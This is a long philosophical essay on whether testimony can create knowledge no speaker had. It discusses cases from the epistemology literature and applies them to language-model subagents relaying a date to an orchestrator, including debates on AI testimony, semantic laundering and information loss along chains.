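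Sebastian Kletzl (2011) argues that Stella does know what she asserts. He compares her to a lecturer on Plato's *Parmenides*, who sometimes says "Parmenides claims that all is one" and sometimes just "all is one", but is reporting the dialogue throughout. Kletzl determines what such a speaker is asserting by how she would defend it. The lecturer would point to the dialogue, and Stella would point to the authorities on evolution. He concludes that she is really asserting that, according to the experts, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she both believes and knows.

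If Kletzl is right, even the strict speaker requirement is consistent with Stella's case. But her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved, not just that experts say so. Carter and Nickel suggest that the pupils might infer the first from the second, and add that standard accounts of transmission may not cover this inference.

### Grant Scholars

Carter and Nickel designed a further case, Grant Scholars, to avoid all three objections. A prominent theory in physics predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and its discovery would be compelling evidence against a religious tenet. A religious foundation called God and Truth gives a very large, unconditional grant to each of three excellent particle physicists who accept the tenet. Each sets up a laboratory, expecting to show that the particle does not appear even in ideal conditions.

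One of the physicists then observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the two best-qualified referees, the other two physicists. They repeat the experiment and get the same result, and *Nature* publishes the paper. Stella, who now teaches an optional physics class for older students, tells them that the particle exists. The author, both referees and Stella all disbelieve that it exists, and Carter and Nickel suggest in a footnote that the journal's editor might too.

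The discovery is new, so Stella cannot have learned of it from a textbook, but some other readers of *Nature* will believe the paper. Suppose she heard about the particle from a colleague who was one of them. Carter and Nickel would answer that still nobody in the chain knows except by testimony. That answer works against Dummett's version of the chain requirement, in which the first speaker must know independently of testimony, but not against Faulkner's, which any earlier knower can satisfy. However, the colleague learned about the particle from an author who did not know, so the colleague is now the counterexample to Faulkner's version. Adding more believing readers to the chain does not help, because the first of them will still have learned from an author who did not know.

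Carter and Nickel point out against Audi that nobody requires Stella to teach the result, since she can choose her own topics. This helps less than they think, because a teacher who is free to leave out a result might still include a false one. The report is safe mainly because two competent referees repeated the experiment. The physicists' religion also helps, since it led all three to expect the opposite result and gave them no motive to see a particle that was not there.

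Carter and Nickel have two replies to Kletzl. The first is that science teachers have a different role from lecturers on a work of fiction. Students take a plain statement about a particle to be about the particle, and Stella knows this and does not qualify what she says. The second is that even if she did mean "according to the author, the particle exists", she would not know that, because the author does not think it exists.

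The reply about the author's beliefs rests on an ambiguity in "according to the author", which can mean what the author thinks or what the author has asserted. Kletzl's principle is about assertion, and Stella knows what the author has asserted. The reply about the teacher's role is better, and the first link in the chain supports it, because the author is not repeating what another expert said. Kletzl could claim that the author asserts only that the evidence supports the particle's existence, which the author does know. But then nearly every scientific paper would be about evidence, and physicists would rarely tell anyone about particles themselves.

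Carter and Nickel also give a courtroom version, adapted from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Katerina does not believe that her fiancé Dmitri killed his father, but when asked in court, she agrees that the evidence suggests he did, because she can see that the court will conclude this. A visitor who has just walked in learns from her that the evidence suggests his guilt. This is weaker than the physics case, because Katerina seems to know the claim she passes on. She refuses to believe that Dmitri is guilty, but the visitor learns only that the evidence suggests it.

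Grant Scholars refutes the chain requirement if the requirement is that some individual in the chain must know, and if the three physicists do not believe their result. The second condition is open to doubt. Many people would probably say that a referee who had repeated the experiment and approved the paper believed in the particle "at least on some level", though Turri did not test such a case. Someone who has this doubt must still answer the Millicent case.

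### What a speaker might have instead of knowledge

Keren's (2019) review of Stephen Wright's book *Knowledge Transmission* gives an example that makes the chain requirement attractive. Larry knows that the Knicks won because Sarah, who was at the game, told him. If she had only made a lucky guess, he would not know. This seems right, but someone who guesses lacks evidence and a reliable method as well as knowledge, so the example does not show which of these Sarah must have for Larry to know. Philosophers who accept cases like Fossil can therefore look for something weaker than knowledge that a guesser would also lack.

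Wright chooses what philosophers call propositional justification. Faulkner illustrates it with a husband who has ample evidence that his wife is having an affair, but who believes it only because a notorious gossip told him. His belief is unjustified because it rests on gossip, but his evidence justifies the proposition that she is having an affair, whether or not he uses that evidence.

Wright (2016), in *The transmission of knowledge and justification*, treats the transmission of justification as basic and uses it to explain the transmission of knowledge. As Graham and Bachman set out the view, a speaker who has propositional justification for a claim, and asserts the claim on that basis, passes that justification to the hearer. The physicist in Grant Scholars has the observations but doesn't believe the claim, and the students know it because they add the belief. Wright thus concedes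 that nobody before the hearer has to know or even believe the claim, but still holds that the hearer's justification comes from the speaker.

*Preserving Reasons* (Longworth 2021) discusses a puzzle by David James Barnett that challenges the view that a speaker's reasons can justify a listener's belief. Sherlock and Clouseau tell the same person two unrelated things. Sherlock has good reasons for what he says and Clouseau has none, but the listener has no evidence that favours either of them. On that view, the listener is justified in believing Sherlock but not Clouseau. Yet it would be irrational for the listener to believe one and suspend judgment about the other without any reason to tell them apart. The same puzzle arises when an orchestrator receives two similarly worded reports, one from a subagent that read a factory's log and one from a subagent that repeated a rumour.

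Longworth explores the reply that a listener who accepts Sherlock's word thereby gains his reasons, so the two cases differ. He argues that a reason can support a belief even if it becomes available only when the person forms the belief. Other philosophers separate knowing from believing rationally, which seems the simpler solution for Wright. The listener can then be equally reasonable in believing both men but gain knowledge only from Sherlock.

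Wright's view does not easily cover the case of Farmer Fred, who only guessed that Randy was trespassing and so had no good justification to pass on. Graham and Bachman mention Fred, Alan's inverted colours and Bertha's matching lesions as difficulties for any view on which the materials of knowledge come from earlier in the chain. They report that Wright is aware of the problem.

Horvath replaces the chain requirement with a requirement that someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source other than testimony. He argues for it by imagining a country in which everyone is blind and people tell their neighbours practically everything they know. However much they talk, none of them will ever learn that blood is red, because no visual information enters the conversation. René meets Horvath's requirement because he can see the match.

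The fair reading of "access" probably covers only sources that the speaker consulted, because the speakers in the cases Horvath uses to support the principle do use their sources. If "access" also included sources that a speaker could have consulted but did not, a subagent that guessed a date would meet the condition as long as it could have opened the plant's log.

Horvath then gives a counterexample to his own principle. Peter never tells anyone anything false. A cosmic event that happens only once in the history of the universe makes him say, in his friend Thomas's living room, that sound waves between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Human speech consists of such waves, so saying this aloud makes it true. Thomas believes it because Peter said it, and doesn't notice that saying it made it true.

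To decide whether Thomas knows, Horvath uses two tests of safety:

- In every nearby possibility in which Thomas forms this belief in the same way, the belief is true.
- In every nearby possibility in which he forms some other belief in the same way, that belief is true as well.

The test about other beliefs excludes cases like a lucky guess at a mathematical truth. The guess could not have been false, since mathematical truths hold in every possibility, but the guesser could easily have guessed something false instead. Thomas's belief passes both tests, even though Peter had no source for what he said. Horvath concludes that one must either give up his principle or deny that safe, true belief is enough for knowledge. He gives up the claim that the principle is necessarily true, but thinks it holds in almost every actual case. He does not count cases to support this, although it is plausible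 for ordinary conversation.

A defender of the principle could reply that Peter did not testify, since the event caused him to say the words. Fred's shout is a more natural counterexample. Fred means what he says and has no reliable source for it, yet Randy still seems to learn that he is on Fred's land.

### Knowledge that belongs to the whole chain

Tyler Burge defended the chain requirement in 1993. In a 2013 postscript, he accepted that nobody in the Fossil case knows about the creature before the children do, but he argued that their knowledge "resides, collectively, in the antecedent chain". The biologists know what such fossils show, and Mr Jones knows what his fossil looks like and draws the right conclusion. Burge compared this to long proofs and scientific explanations that no one person fully grasps.

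Burge thus drops the claim that an individual must know, but still holds that there must be knowledge in the chain. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. People learn from scientific instruments that display their readings in ordinary language, without supposing that the instruments know anything. Carter and Nickel ask why human testimony should be different, and say that Burge needs a strong independent reason to require knowledge in the chain.

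Research by large teams may provide a case in which no one earlier in the chain knows. In 1985 John Hardwig described an experiment on charm particles that took 99 physicists and about 280 person-years of work. None of them could have set out all the evidence for the result. Hardwig argued that either people can know such a result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it. He preferred the second view.

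Faulkner adds an example from the USS *Palau* before GPS. Eight men fixed the ship's position every three minutes as it approached port. Some took bearings on landmarks, one measured the depth, and a plotter drew the bearings on a chart and checked the depth against it. Suppose the plotter oddly believes that all depth measurements are wrong, but follows the procedure anyway. The head of navigation can still learn from him where the ship is. Mr Jones likewise combines what he observes with what biologists know, and his private opinion of the theory makes no difference.

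Faulkner adds that if nobody knew that evolutionary theory was true, or if Mr Jones did not know what his fossil looked like, nobody would be tempted to say that the children knew about the creature. So the appeal to collective knowledge has some content, since it implies that certain changes to the story would leave the children ignorant. But Lackey can agree, because either change would also make Mr Jones's statement less reliable. The changes show that the children depend on what other people know, but not that those people already knew, collectively, about the creature.

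If collective knowledge were simply distributed knowledge, it would also be too easy to have. The fact about the creature followed from what Mr Jones and the biologists knew as soon as he picked up the fossil, but unproved theorems also follow from axioms that mathematicians know. If that were enough for collective knowledge, someone who guessed a theorem correctly could pass on knowledge of it. Burge avoids this result by including the inference that Mr Jones actually makes. It is then unclear what saying that the chain knew adds to saying that people knew the premises and one of them reasoned correctly.

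It is even less clear in Grant Scholars. The paper's author has made the observation, understands the theory and can see what follows, so the knowledge is not spread across several people. The author lacks only belief, and nobody else in the chain believes the result either. To say that the chain knows about the particle, one has to drop the belief requirement for groups while keeping it for individuals.

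On Faulkner's account, there can be collective knowledge without a knower, whether a person or a group. A claim counts as collective knowledge if the right kind of evidence and argument supports it and the group has access to them. Suppose a scientist publishes a discovery and dies, the referees and copy editor die too, and everyone else forgets the paper. A reader who finds it in a library can still learn from it, because the evidence is there and people with the necessary background can understand it.

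Faulkner argues that how well placed readers are depends on more than the reliability of a report. He follows Boaz Miller in comparing two versions of the 1919 announcement that observations of an eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity. In one, which Faulkner takes to be what happened, Arthur Eddington discarded 18 photographic plates without a good reason, and those plates would have changed the result. In the other, the experiment was a genuine success. Faulkner says that newspaper reports of the announcement would be equally reliable in both versions, since the theory is true, but that readers would be better placed in the second.

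Readers probably would be better placed, but the two versions may still differ in reliability. An astronomer who throws away unwelcome plates might well have announced success even if the theory had been false, so Lackey can say that the newspaper's statement was unreliable in that version. The example shows that the quality of the experiment matters, which she need not deny.

Collective knowledge is a good explanation when we can say who knew which premises and who drew the conclusion, as we can for Mr Jones's fossil and the ship's position. When the only evidence that the chain knew is that the hearer knows, collective knowledge is merely stipulated. Nobody before Randy knew anything that would establish that he was on Fred's land, and calling Fred's guess part of a collective would not change that.

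Burge also argues that human testimony is reliable because it depends on people's rational capacities. This might explain why people differ from instruments, but it applies to testimony in general and does not show that a particular chain contained knowledge.

### Whether testimony can create justification

If Wright is correct that justification is the central issue, cases like Fossil and Grant Scholars do not settle the dispute. In them, hearers gain knowledge that nobody had before, but the justification for it already existed. In a July conference talk, Shimizu (2026) said that defenders of generation have not fully answered this challenge, because they have developed their view for knowledge and much less for justification.

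Shimizu looks for an answer in the philosophy of memory, where the same dispute is more developed. Lackey argued in 2005 that memory can generate knowledge, and since a 2007 paper by Senor, the discussion has mainly been about whether memory preserves or generates propositional justification. Shimizu uses Miyazono and Tooming's 2025 analysis of that distinction to work out when testimony transmits justification and when it generates it.

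The comparison with memory might help with Millicent's case. One could say that Bradley receives the justification she got from her eyesight but not her reason for doubt, or that he gains justification that nobody had. The same question arises with memory, because someone who forgets a misleading reason for doubt may end up better justified without having learned anything new. Neither case adds evidence, so "generation" here may only mean that an obstacle to justification is gone.

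The answer also depends on what justifies a hearer. Wright (2014), in *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, distinguishes several explanations. On one, hearers use their own reasons to infer that a claim is true from the fact that someone made it. This justification is nearly always new, since the speaker did not have the hearer's reasons. On another, hearers are justified because they form the belief by a reliable process. Randy could then be justified even though Fred was not, because farmers rarely shout at trespassers who are somewhere else. Even Audi allows that testimony can generate justification, so defenders of generation need a case in which the new justification is good enough for knowledge, not just enough to make it reasonable to believe an unsupported report.

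### The date of the discharge

If Subagent A knows that the discharge began on 3 March because it accepted this from a press summary whose writer knew it, then on all of these positions the orchestrator can know it too. Lackey and Graham add the condition that A would not have reported a date if it had found none. If A would have reported some plausible date anyway, its report is like Jill's story about the orca, and the orchestrator does not learn the date from it even though A knows the date.

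If A does not know the date, whether the orchestrator can know it depends on what happened earlier. The writer may have known the date, while A copied it without any view about whether it was true. Or the writer may have read 3 March in the plant's log and reported it accurately, but disbelieved it because a friend at the plant, whom the writer had no good reason to trust, had sworn that the log was wrong. In that case the writer lacked belief in the date, but the friend's word was not a defeater. Or the writer may have guessed. The table gives the result for each case, assuming the date is correct.

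| Position | A knows | Only the writer knew | Writer reported the log but disbelieved it | Writer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker requirement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chain requirement | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Justification passes on (Wright) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The chain knows collectively (Burge) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone used a non-testimonial source (Horvath) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost never |
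| The report or channel is reliable (Lackey, Graham) | If reliable | If reliable | If reliable | Not usually |

Wright, Burge and Horvath agree until the case in which the writer guesses, and even there Horvath allows only rare exceptions. Lackey and Graham allow a more ordinary one. Suppose the newspaper's software checks every date against readings from a sensor on the plant's outflow pipe and blocks any article whose date does not match. The writer does not know this, and nobody has looked at the readings. The writer guesses 3 March, the software lets the article through, and A copies the date.

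No speaker in this chain knew the date, had good evidence for it or used a reliable source. But the software would have stopped a wrong date from reaching A, just as Frank would have intervened if the milk carton had been empty. On Graham's view, the orchestrator can know the date, provided it is justified in accepting the report and A copies dates accurately. Wright and Burge would have to either deny this or count the sensor and the software as part of the chain.

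## Whether a subagent's report counts as testimony

So far we have allowed that Subagent A might know when the discharge began. But many philosophers think that language models cannot know anything, and some would add that models cannot testify. Stella's faith keeps her from knowing about one topic, but if these philosophers are right, a subagent knows nothing that it reports. It is then unclear whether cases about human speakers apply to subagents at all.

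### Someone to answer for the claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for the output. They start from the common view that machines cannot be morally responsible. Their own reason for holding it is that a machine has no expressive face or body, so we could not tell whether it felt remorse or suffered from a punishment. They also draw on Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not grasp what the words commit a speaker to. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, a machine can never take on such a commitment because nobody can hold it to account, so it cannot assert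 anything or testify.

The output, then, is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this because someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine already. This person need not be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that they have seen it perform reliably over time and that their peers respect their judgment. But they remain answerable for its errors, and pointing to the machine's output is at best an excuse.

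Another of Brandom's examples, which Sparrow and Flenady also discuss, casts doubt on the claim that output is worthless unless someone vouches for it. A parrot has learned to squawk "That is red" reliably at red things. It asserts nothing, but Brandom accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady say that people who rely on a machine in this way are responsible for doing so. That is true of any inference, including one from smoke to fire, and smoke is evidence of fire before anyone vouches for it. The squawk is evidence because the parrot is reliable, and vouching for it adds someone to blame if the parrot is wrong.

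People can also be responsible for unreliable output. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that a chatbot on a German cosmetic surgery clinic's website described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. In May 2026 a court in Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment is not yet final. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this case and a Canadian one may mark a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites say. Liability may push companies to make their chatbots more accurate, but the clinic's responsibility did not make its chatbot's statement better evidence.

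The longer the chain of models, the harder it is to say who should vouch for a report. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider whether AI systems make "proxy assertions" on behalf of people, much as a press officer speaks for a company. But it is hard to see whom A would be speaking for in our example, since the user has never seen A's report and the developer knows nothing about the river. Sparrow and Flenady themselves worry that we might unjustly hold people responsible for claims they could not stand behind.

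### Between a person and an instrument

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that machines lack what philosophers usually require of a testifier. They have no intention to testify, nobody can assess them as rational and responsible agents, and people can rely on them but not trust them in the full sense, since a machine can fail but cannot betray anyone. Yet people do form beliefs from machines that use ordinary sentences, as when a car's navigation system announces that road 31 is closed. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman had already argued that such beliefs belong to neither testimony nor instrument readings. They differ from instrument readings because the navigation system states a proposition instead of giving a sign like a gauge.

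Freiman's alternative is "AI-testimony", by which a human being gains knowledge from a conversational AI under four conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- The hearer experiences it in much the same way as being told by a person.
- The proposition is true.

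The second condition excludes recorded railway announcements. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from its owner's brother, though the message is still the brother's testimony. The date A gives is harder to classify, because a human writer put it in the press summary but did not send it to the user, and A composed the sentence that contains it.

The definition is too broad to serve as a test for knowledge, because a chatbot that guesses a date correctly could meet all four conditions. It works better as a name for knowledge that a person has for some further reason, such as the system's reliability. The definition also requires a human hearer, so subagent A's report to the orchestrator cannot be AI-testimony, although the orchestrator's answer to the user can be.

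Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify and sees no need for an intermediate category. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, contrasts revising the concept of testimony with keeping it and modelling AI systems as if they were testifiers. According to *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), ordinary users already treat chatbots as informants, arguing with them and citing them, while researchers and developers may treat the same output as data to verify.

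The label matters less than it might seem. Freiman notes that Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but Fricker accepts that a traveller who learns the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing the announcement.

### A source that has no beliefs

Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* (2025) examines a family of principles according to which a source cannot give what it lacks. The principle for testimony, called the speaker requirement, applies only when a hearer believes a claim solely on the speaker's word.

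Baggio argues against the principle by comparing Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, with an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X. Tom has had unexplained muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for over five years. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. His doctors come to believe the diagnosis and eventually confirm it. HealthBot-X has no beliefs about medicine, but Baggio thinks it does for the doctors what Stella does for her pupils. If the two swapped places, and Stella could process the medical data as the system does, the doctors and pupils would learn just as much.

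Baggio uses a comparison with the heart to answer the objection that a machine cannot testify because nobody can hold it to a norm. A heart can pump well or badly, even though nobody blames it for failing. A diagnostic system likewise has a function it can perform well or badly, and Baggio thinks this is enough for its output to count as testimony in a broad sense.

The antibody test makes the story a weaker counterexample than Baggio suggests, because once the result is in, the doctors no longer rely solely on the system. Baggio replies that they already had a basic understanding of Tom's condition before the test. Perhaps they did, but a suggestion that he might have a disease hardly gives them knowledge that he has it. A better counterexample would be a system with a long record of correct diagnoses, whose firm diagnosis the doctors accepted without a test.

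### Whether language models know anything

Experts disagree about whether machines like subagents could know what they report. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The table gives the answers to two of the survey's questions. Respondents not shown were undecided or gave no clear answer.

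| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The answers to the first question are about the models of 2024 and may have changed since. When asked whether non-human entities in general can know things, only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists said no.

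Whether a model knows what it reports depends largely on the definition of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The model did not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it did if knowledge requires only a justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why they are mammals. The most popular definition among the philosophers, favoured by 62 percent, was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test a model for this.

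If the sceptics are right that language models have no beliefs, then no subagent knows anything it reports, because knowledge requires belief. Whenever someone learns from a subagent's report, the report has generated knowledge, but only in the trivial sense in which a pocket calculator does when it shows the product of two large numbers. The calculator is a counterexample to the speaker requirement only if it counts as a speaker, and a philosopher who denies that machines have minds will probably deny that too.

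The orchestrator is also a language model, so it cannot learn the date. If anyone comes to know the date, it is the user who reads the final answer and believes it. If the orchestrator saves its answer in a database and nobody opens it, nobody has learned the date yet. Saying that the orchestrator "can know" the date then means only that a user who believed its answer would know it.

The chain requirement is still relevant on this view because the chain has a human at each end, the press writer and the user. We can still ask whether the user can know the date if the writer did not, and that question does not depend on what happens inside the models between them.

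### The teacher and the relay

When critics deny that the hearers in these cases gain knowledge, Baggio answers that the teacher and the medical system both draw on highly reliable sources. This is a good answer for those two cases, but it does not cover an unverified relay. Subagent A has only a line from a press summary and does not know what the writer based it on. A may lack belief, as Stella does, but the main problem is that A also lacks the evidence she has. Her case shows at most that a speaker can give hearers knowledge without believing what she says, and it gives no reason to think she could do so without evidence.

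If the evidence had favoured another account of human origins, Stella would have found this out in the library and taught it. But if the discharge had begun on 4 March, A would have reported that date only if the summary gave it. A's report can therefore be no more reliable than the summary, unless something else in the system corrects it.

Stella does more than relay what she has read. She has dug up no fossils and takes her lesson from books, but she looked for reliable books and can see that the evidence is overwhelming. There is no sharp boundary between relaying and what she does. A subagent that rejected an anonymous post, compared two newspapers and chose the one that quoted the plant's manager would be closer to Stella than to A, even if it never opened the plant's log.

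### Four versions of one report

Whether the user learns the date from a relay like A therefore depends on the rest of the system. In each version below, the discharge did begin on 3 March, A copies that date from the press summary, and the user believes the orchestrator's answer and has no reason to doubt it.

In the first version, the writer knew the date, so the user can know it too, if the models do not often distort such dates. A and the orchestrator may also know it, if models can know anything. The user learns the date from the writer's testimony, which A only passes on, as Ian did for the internet provider.

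In the second case, the writer guessed the date, so nobody knows it, including the user. The orchestrator may have excellent reasons to accept what A reports, and the user to accept what the orchestrator reports, but they are right by luck. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Finding the date in five newspapers would not help A if they had all copied it from the same summary.

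In the third, the writer guessed, but the orchestrator opens the plant's log and finds 3 March there. The user can now know the date, and so can the orchestrator if models can know things. This knowledge does not rest on A's testimony, because A's report only gave the orchestrator something to look up, as HealthBot-X gave the doctors a test to order. The orchestrator relies on an instrument if a sensor recorded the date, or on a clerk's testimony if a clerk typed it. The user, who has not seen the log, relies on the orchestrator's answer, which is testimony only if machines can testify.

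In the fourth case, the writer guessed and the orchestrator checks nothing, but a program compares every date in A's reports with the log and blocks any report with a date that differs. It finds no difference and lets the report through. The program has the same role as Frank, who would have spoken up if the milk carton had been empty. On Graham's theory, the orchestrator's acceptance of the date has a safe basis, so the user can come to know the date by testimony although neither the writer nor A knew it. On Lackey's theory, A's own statement is unreliable, because A would have written a wrong date just as readily. But the orchestrator's statement to the user is reliable, because the program would have blocked a wrong date. The user can learn from that statement if they have good reasons to accept it, though Lackey reserves the word "testimony" for persons.

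This only works if the program is a real check. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that a system can correct fresh errors only if evidence reaches it, the check is sufficiently independent, the system can attribute the discrepancy, and the revision improves the output. A program that compared A's date with the same press summary would not be independent enough. Reynolds credits the ability to correct errors to the whole arrangement of models, tools and checkers. This fits the fourth version well, because A does exactly what it did in the second, when nobody knew the date.

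### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that the software around a model can make a guess look like evidence. In their main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert". The tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers "High risk". The software files this answer as a tool result, as it would a database record, and the agent treats it as an observation. An orchestrator could treat a subagent's report the same way.

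They define the warrant of a proposition P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

Here O is the set of observations that ground P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from O to P. A step increases warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant crosses a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant although no such step has taken place. To prevent it, they sort tools into three classes:

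- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world.
- Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations in a fixed way.
- Generators, such as language models, produce propositions, which must never count as observations.

Their central result, the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", makes three assumptions about a system. The system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable propositions. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of tool. It also gives each proposition a status, such as fit to assert, which the output of language models may influence. In the proof, an agent produces a claim, p₁, and a tool sends it to a second model, which returns p₂. The system accepts p₂ as an observation and uses it to set the status of p₁. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that claims of one type are certifying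 each other, and that circular justification is inevitable in any such system.

The conclusion does not follow. Justification is circular if a claim ends up supporting itself, and two claims can be of the same type without that happening. Two human witnesses are the same type of source, yet one can confirm what the other says if she also saw the event. In the proof, the second model receives only p₁, so its approval looks empty. A subagent that opens the plant's log brings in a new observation, which increases warrant by the paper's own definition. The third assumption, that model outputs may influence a claim's status, is also too weak to justify the word "inevitable".

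The argument does identify a real fault in a narrower class of systems. In another of Romanchuk and Bondar's examples, one agent recommends giving a task priority, a second agent replies that the analysis is correct, and the system records the reply as evidence. If the second agent has looked at nothing new, its reply adds very little. The agent might catch an impossible date like 31 February because, as Reynolds points out, models can inherit the effects of past human correction through their training. But it could not discover that the discharge began a day later than A reported. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that a more capable model would not solve this, because it would have no more access to the log.

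Their remedy goes much further. Their sample code grades every generator's output as "always weak", however reliable the generator is. They accept elsewhere that a system could preserve warrant through a model if it had explicit guarantees for doing so, but the code makes no exception for such a system. A subagent that had copied ten thousand dates from logs without an error would get the same grade as one that made them up.

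They present this as part of a rejection of internalism, since they hold that coherence, confidence and good argument within a model are not enough for knowledge. That is a good reason not to trust a report just because it sounds convincing, but not a reason to distrust a report from a reliable source. The best-known alternative to internalism is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI systems in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They hold that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth if it reliably tracks it.

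Romanchuk and Bondar could answer that they are not reliabilists, since they say warrant depends only on a claim's connection to observations and never on the quality of the component that produced it. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a sensor's reading should count as an observation. The obvious explanation is that sensors respond reliably to the world, and some models may do so too. Their rule also depends on where a claim came from, although they criticise systems that assign warrant by channel. They would grade the same date as strong if it came from a database and weak if it came from a model.

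Human testimony is a further problem. A witness's report seems to belong with the generators, because a witness is not a sensor and does not transform data in a fixed way. If it does belong there, it is always weak, and nobody could learn the date of the discharge from the plant's manager. The problem gets worse if a clerk types the manager's statement into the plant's log. A database query then returns the statement as an observation even though it has only been copied, which is semantic laundering by the paper's own definition.

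They could avoid this by treating the fact that the manager said "3 March" as the observation and adding a validated rule that the manager is usually right about such dates. Many philosophers of testimony would accept something like this. But if a track record can validate a rule about a manager, it can also validate one about a subagent, so the subagent's reports would no longer always be weak.

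## Formal models of what a chain can lose and add

Romanchuk and Bondar grade every claim from a language model as weak, however often the model is right. With probability theory we can measure more finely how much information about the river a report gives the orchestrator, how much of it each relay loses, and how much the orchestrator can recover from other evidence. Logic helps with conclusions that follow only from several reports together. Both simplify what philosophers mean by knowledge, but they let us calculate whether a chain could end up with more of it than any single link had.

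### Perfect copies

Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on information, which he defines through probability in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). A signal carries the information that P if the probability of P is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

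Dretske insists on a probability of 1 partly because of what he calls the Xerox principle. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that P, then the first carries the information that P. Suppose the plant's log can give 3 March as the start date only if the discharge began then, the press summary can give that date only if the log does, and Subagent A can report it only if the summary does. A's report then carries the information that the discharge began on 3 March, and so would the report of a tenth relay after A, if each relay met the same condition.

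If a probability of 90 percent were enough to pass information on, the principle would fail, because every link in a chain could meet that threshold while the whole chain fell short. For example, the report could make it 91 percent probable that the log gives the date as 3 March, and the log could make it 91 percent probable that the discharge began then, while the report made that start date less than 90 percent probable.

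Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replies that we should expect a "decay of information" along a chain, since real copying is subject to error and people allow for it. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, yet it would be absurd to say that experiments using them convey no information. Dretske deals with such doubts by holding some background conditions fixed, for instance that the spring in a gauge has not broken, and counting only the possibilities they leave open. That is reasonable for a good gauge, but if a language model makes a copying error in one of every twenty reports, it is hard to treat such errors as too remote to count. Suppes's graded notion is therefore more useful for subagents.

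The Xerox principle is about information, and someone in a chain can know something without passing on information about it. Dretske describes a gullible person who believes almost anything, including that there are three elephants in your backyard. If he sees elephants there, he knows they are there, but his report gives us no information because he would have said the same on anybody's word. Graham concludes that hearers ordinarily learn from testimony because information flows from the speaker's evidence, through the speaker's belief and statement, to the hearer. The speaker usually has knowledge too, which would explain why people think knowledge is what gets passed on.

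Whether the principle holds also depends on how one defines information. According to The Informational Turn's *Properties of Information Flow*, it is valid on Dretske's definition but fails in standard logics of counterfactuals, and some philosophers define information by what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that if the log had not said 3 March, the reason would have been a clerk's slip, and the press writer would have copied the wrong date. Suppose also that only a strike could have delayed the discharge. A strike would have led to a later date in the log, but it would also have closed the office, and the writer would have taken 3 March from the plant's published schedule. The log depends on the discharge and the summary depends on the log, but the summary would have said 3 March even if the discharge had begun later. Checking each link separately therefore does not show that the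 whole chain is reliable.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory can describe imperfect copies because it measures amounts of information. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(Y; X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a basic theorem about this quantity to language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C the context that an agent has read, and M the message it writes. If M depends on Y only through C, then

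I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

This is the data-processing inequality. Tran and Kiela also show that the best possible guess of Y from the full context is at least as good as the best possible guess from the message. This is because someone who holds the full context could write the same kind of message and apply any method of guessing Y to it, with the same error rate.

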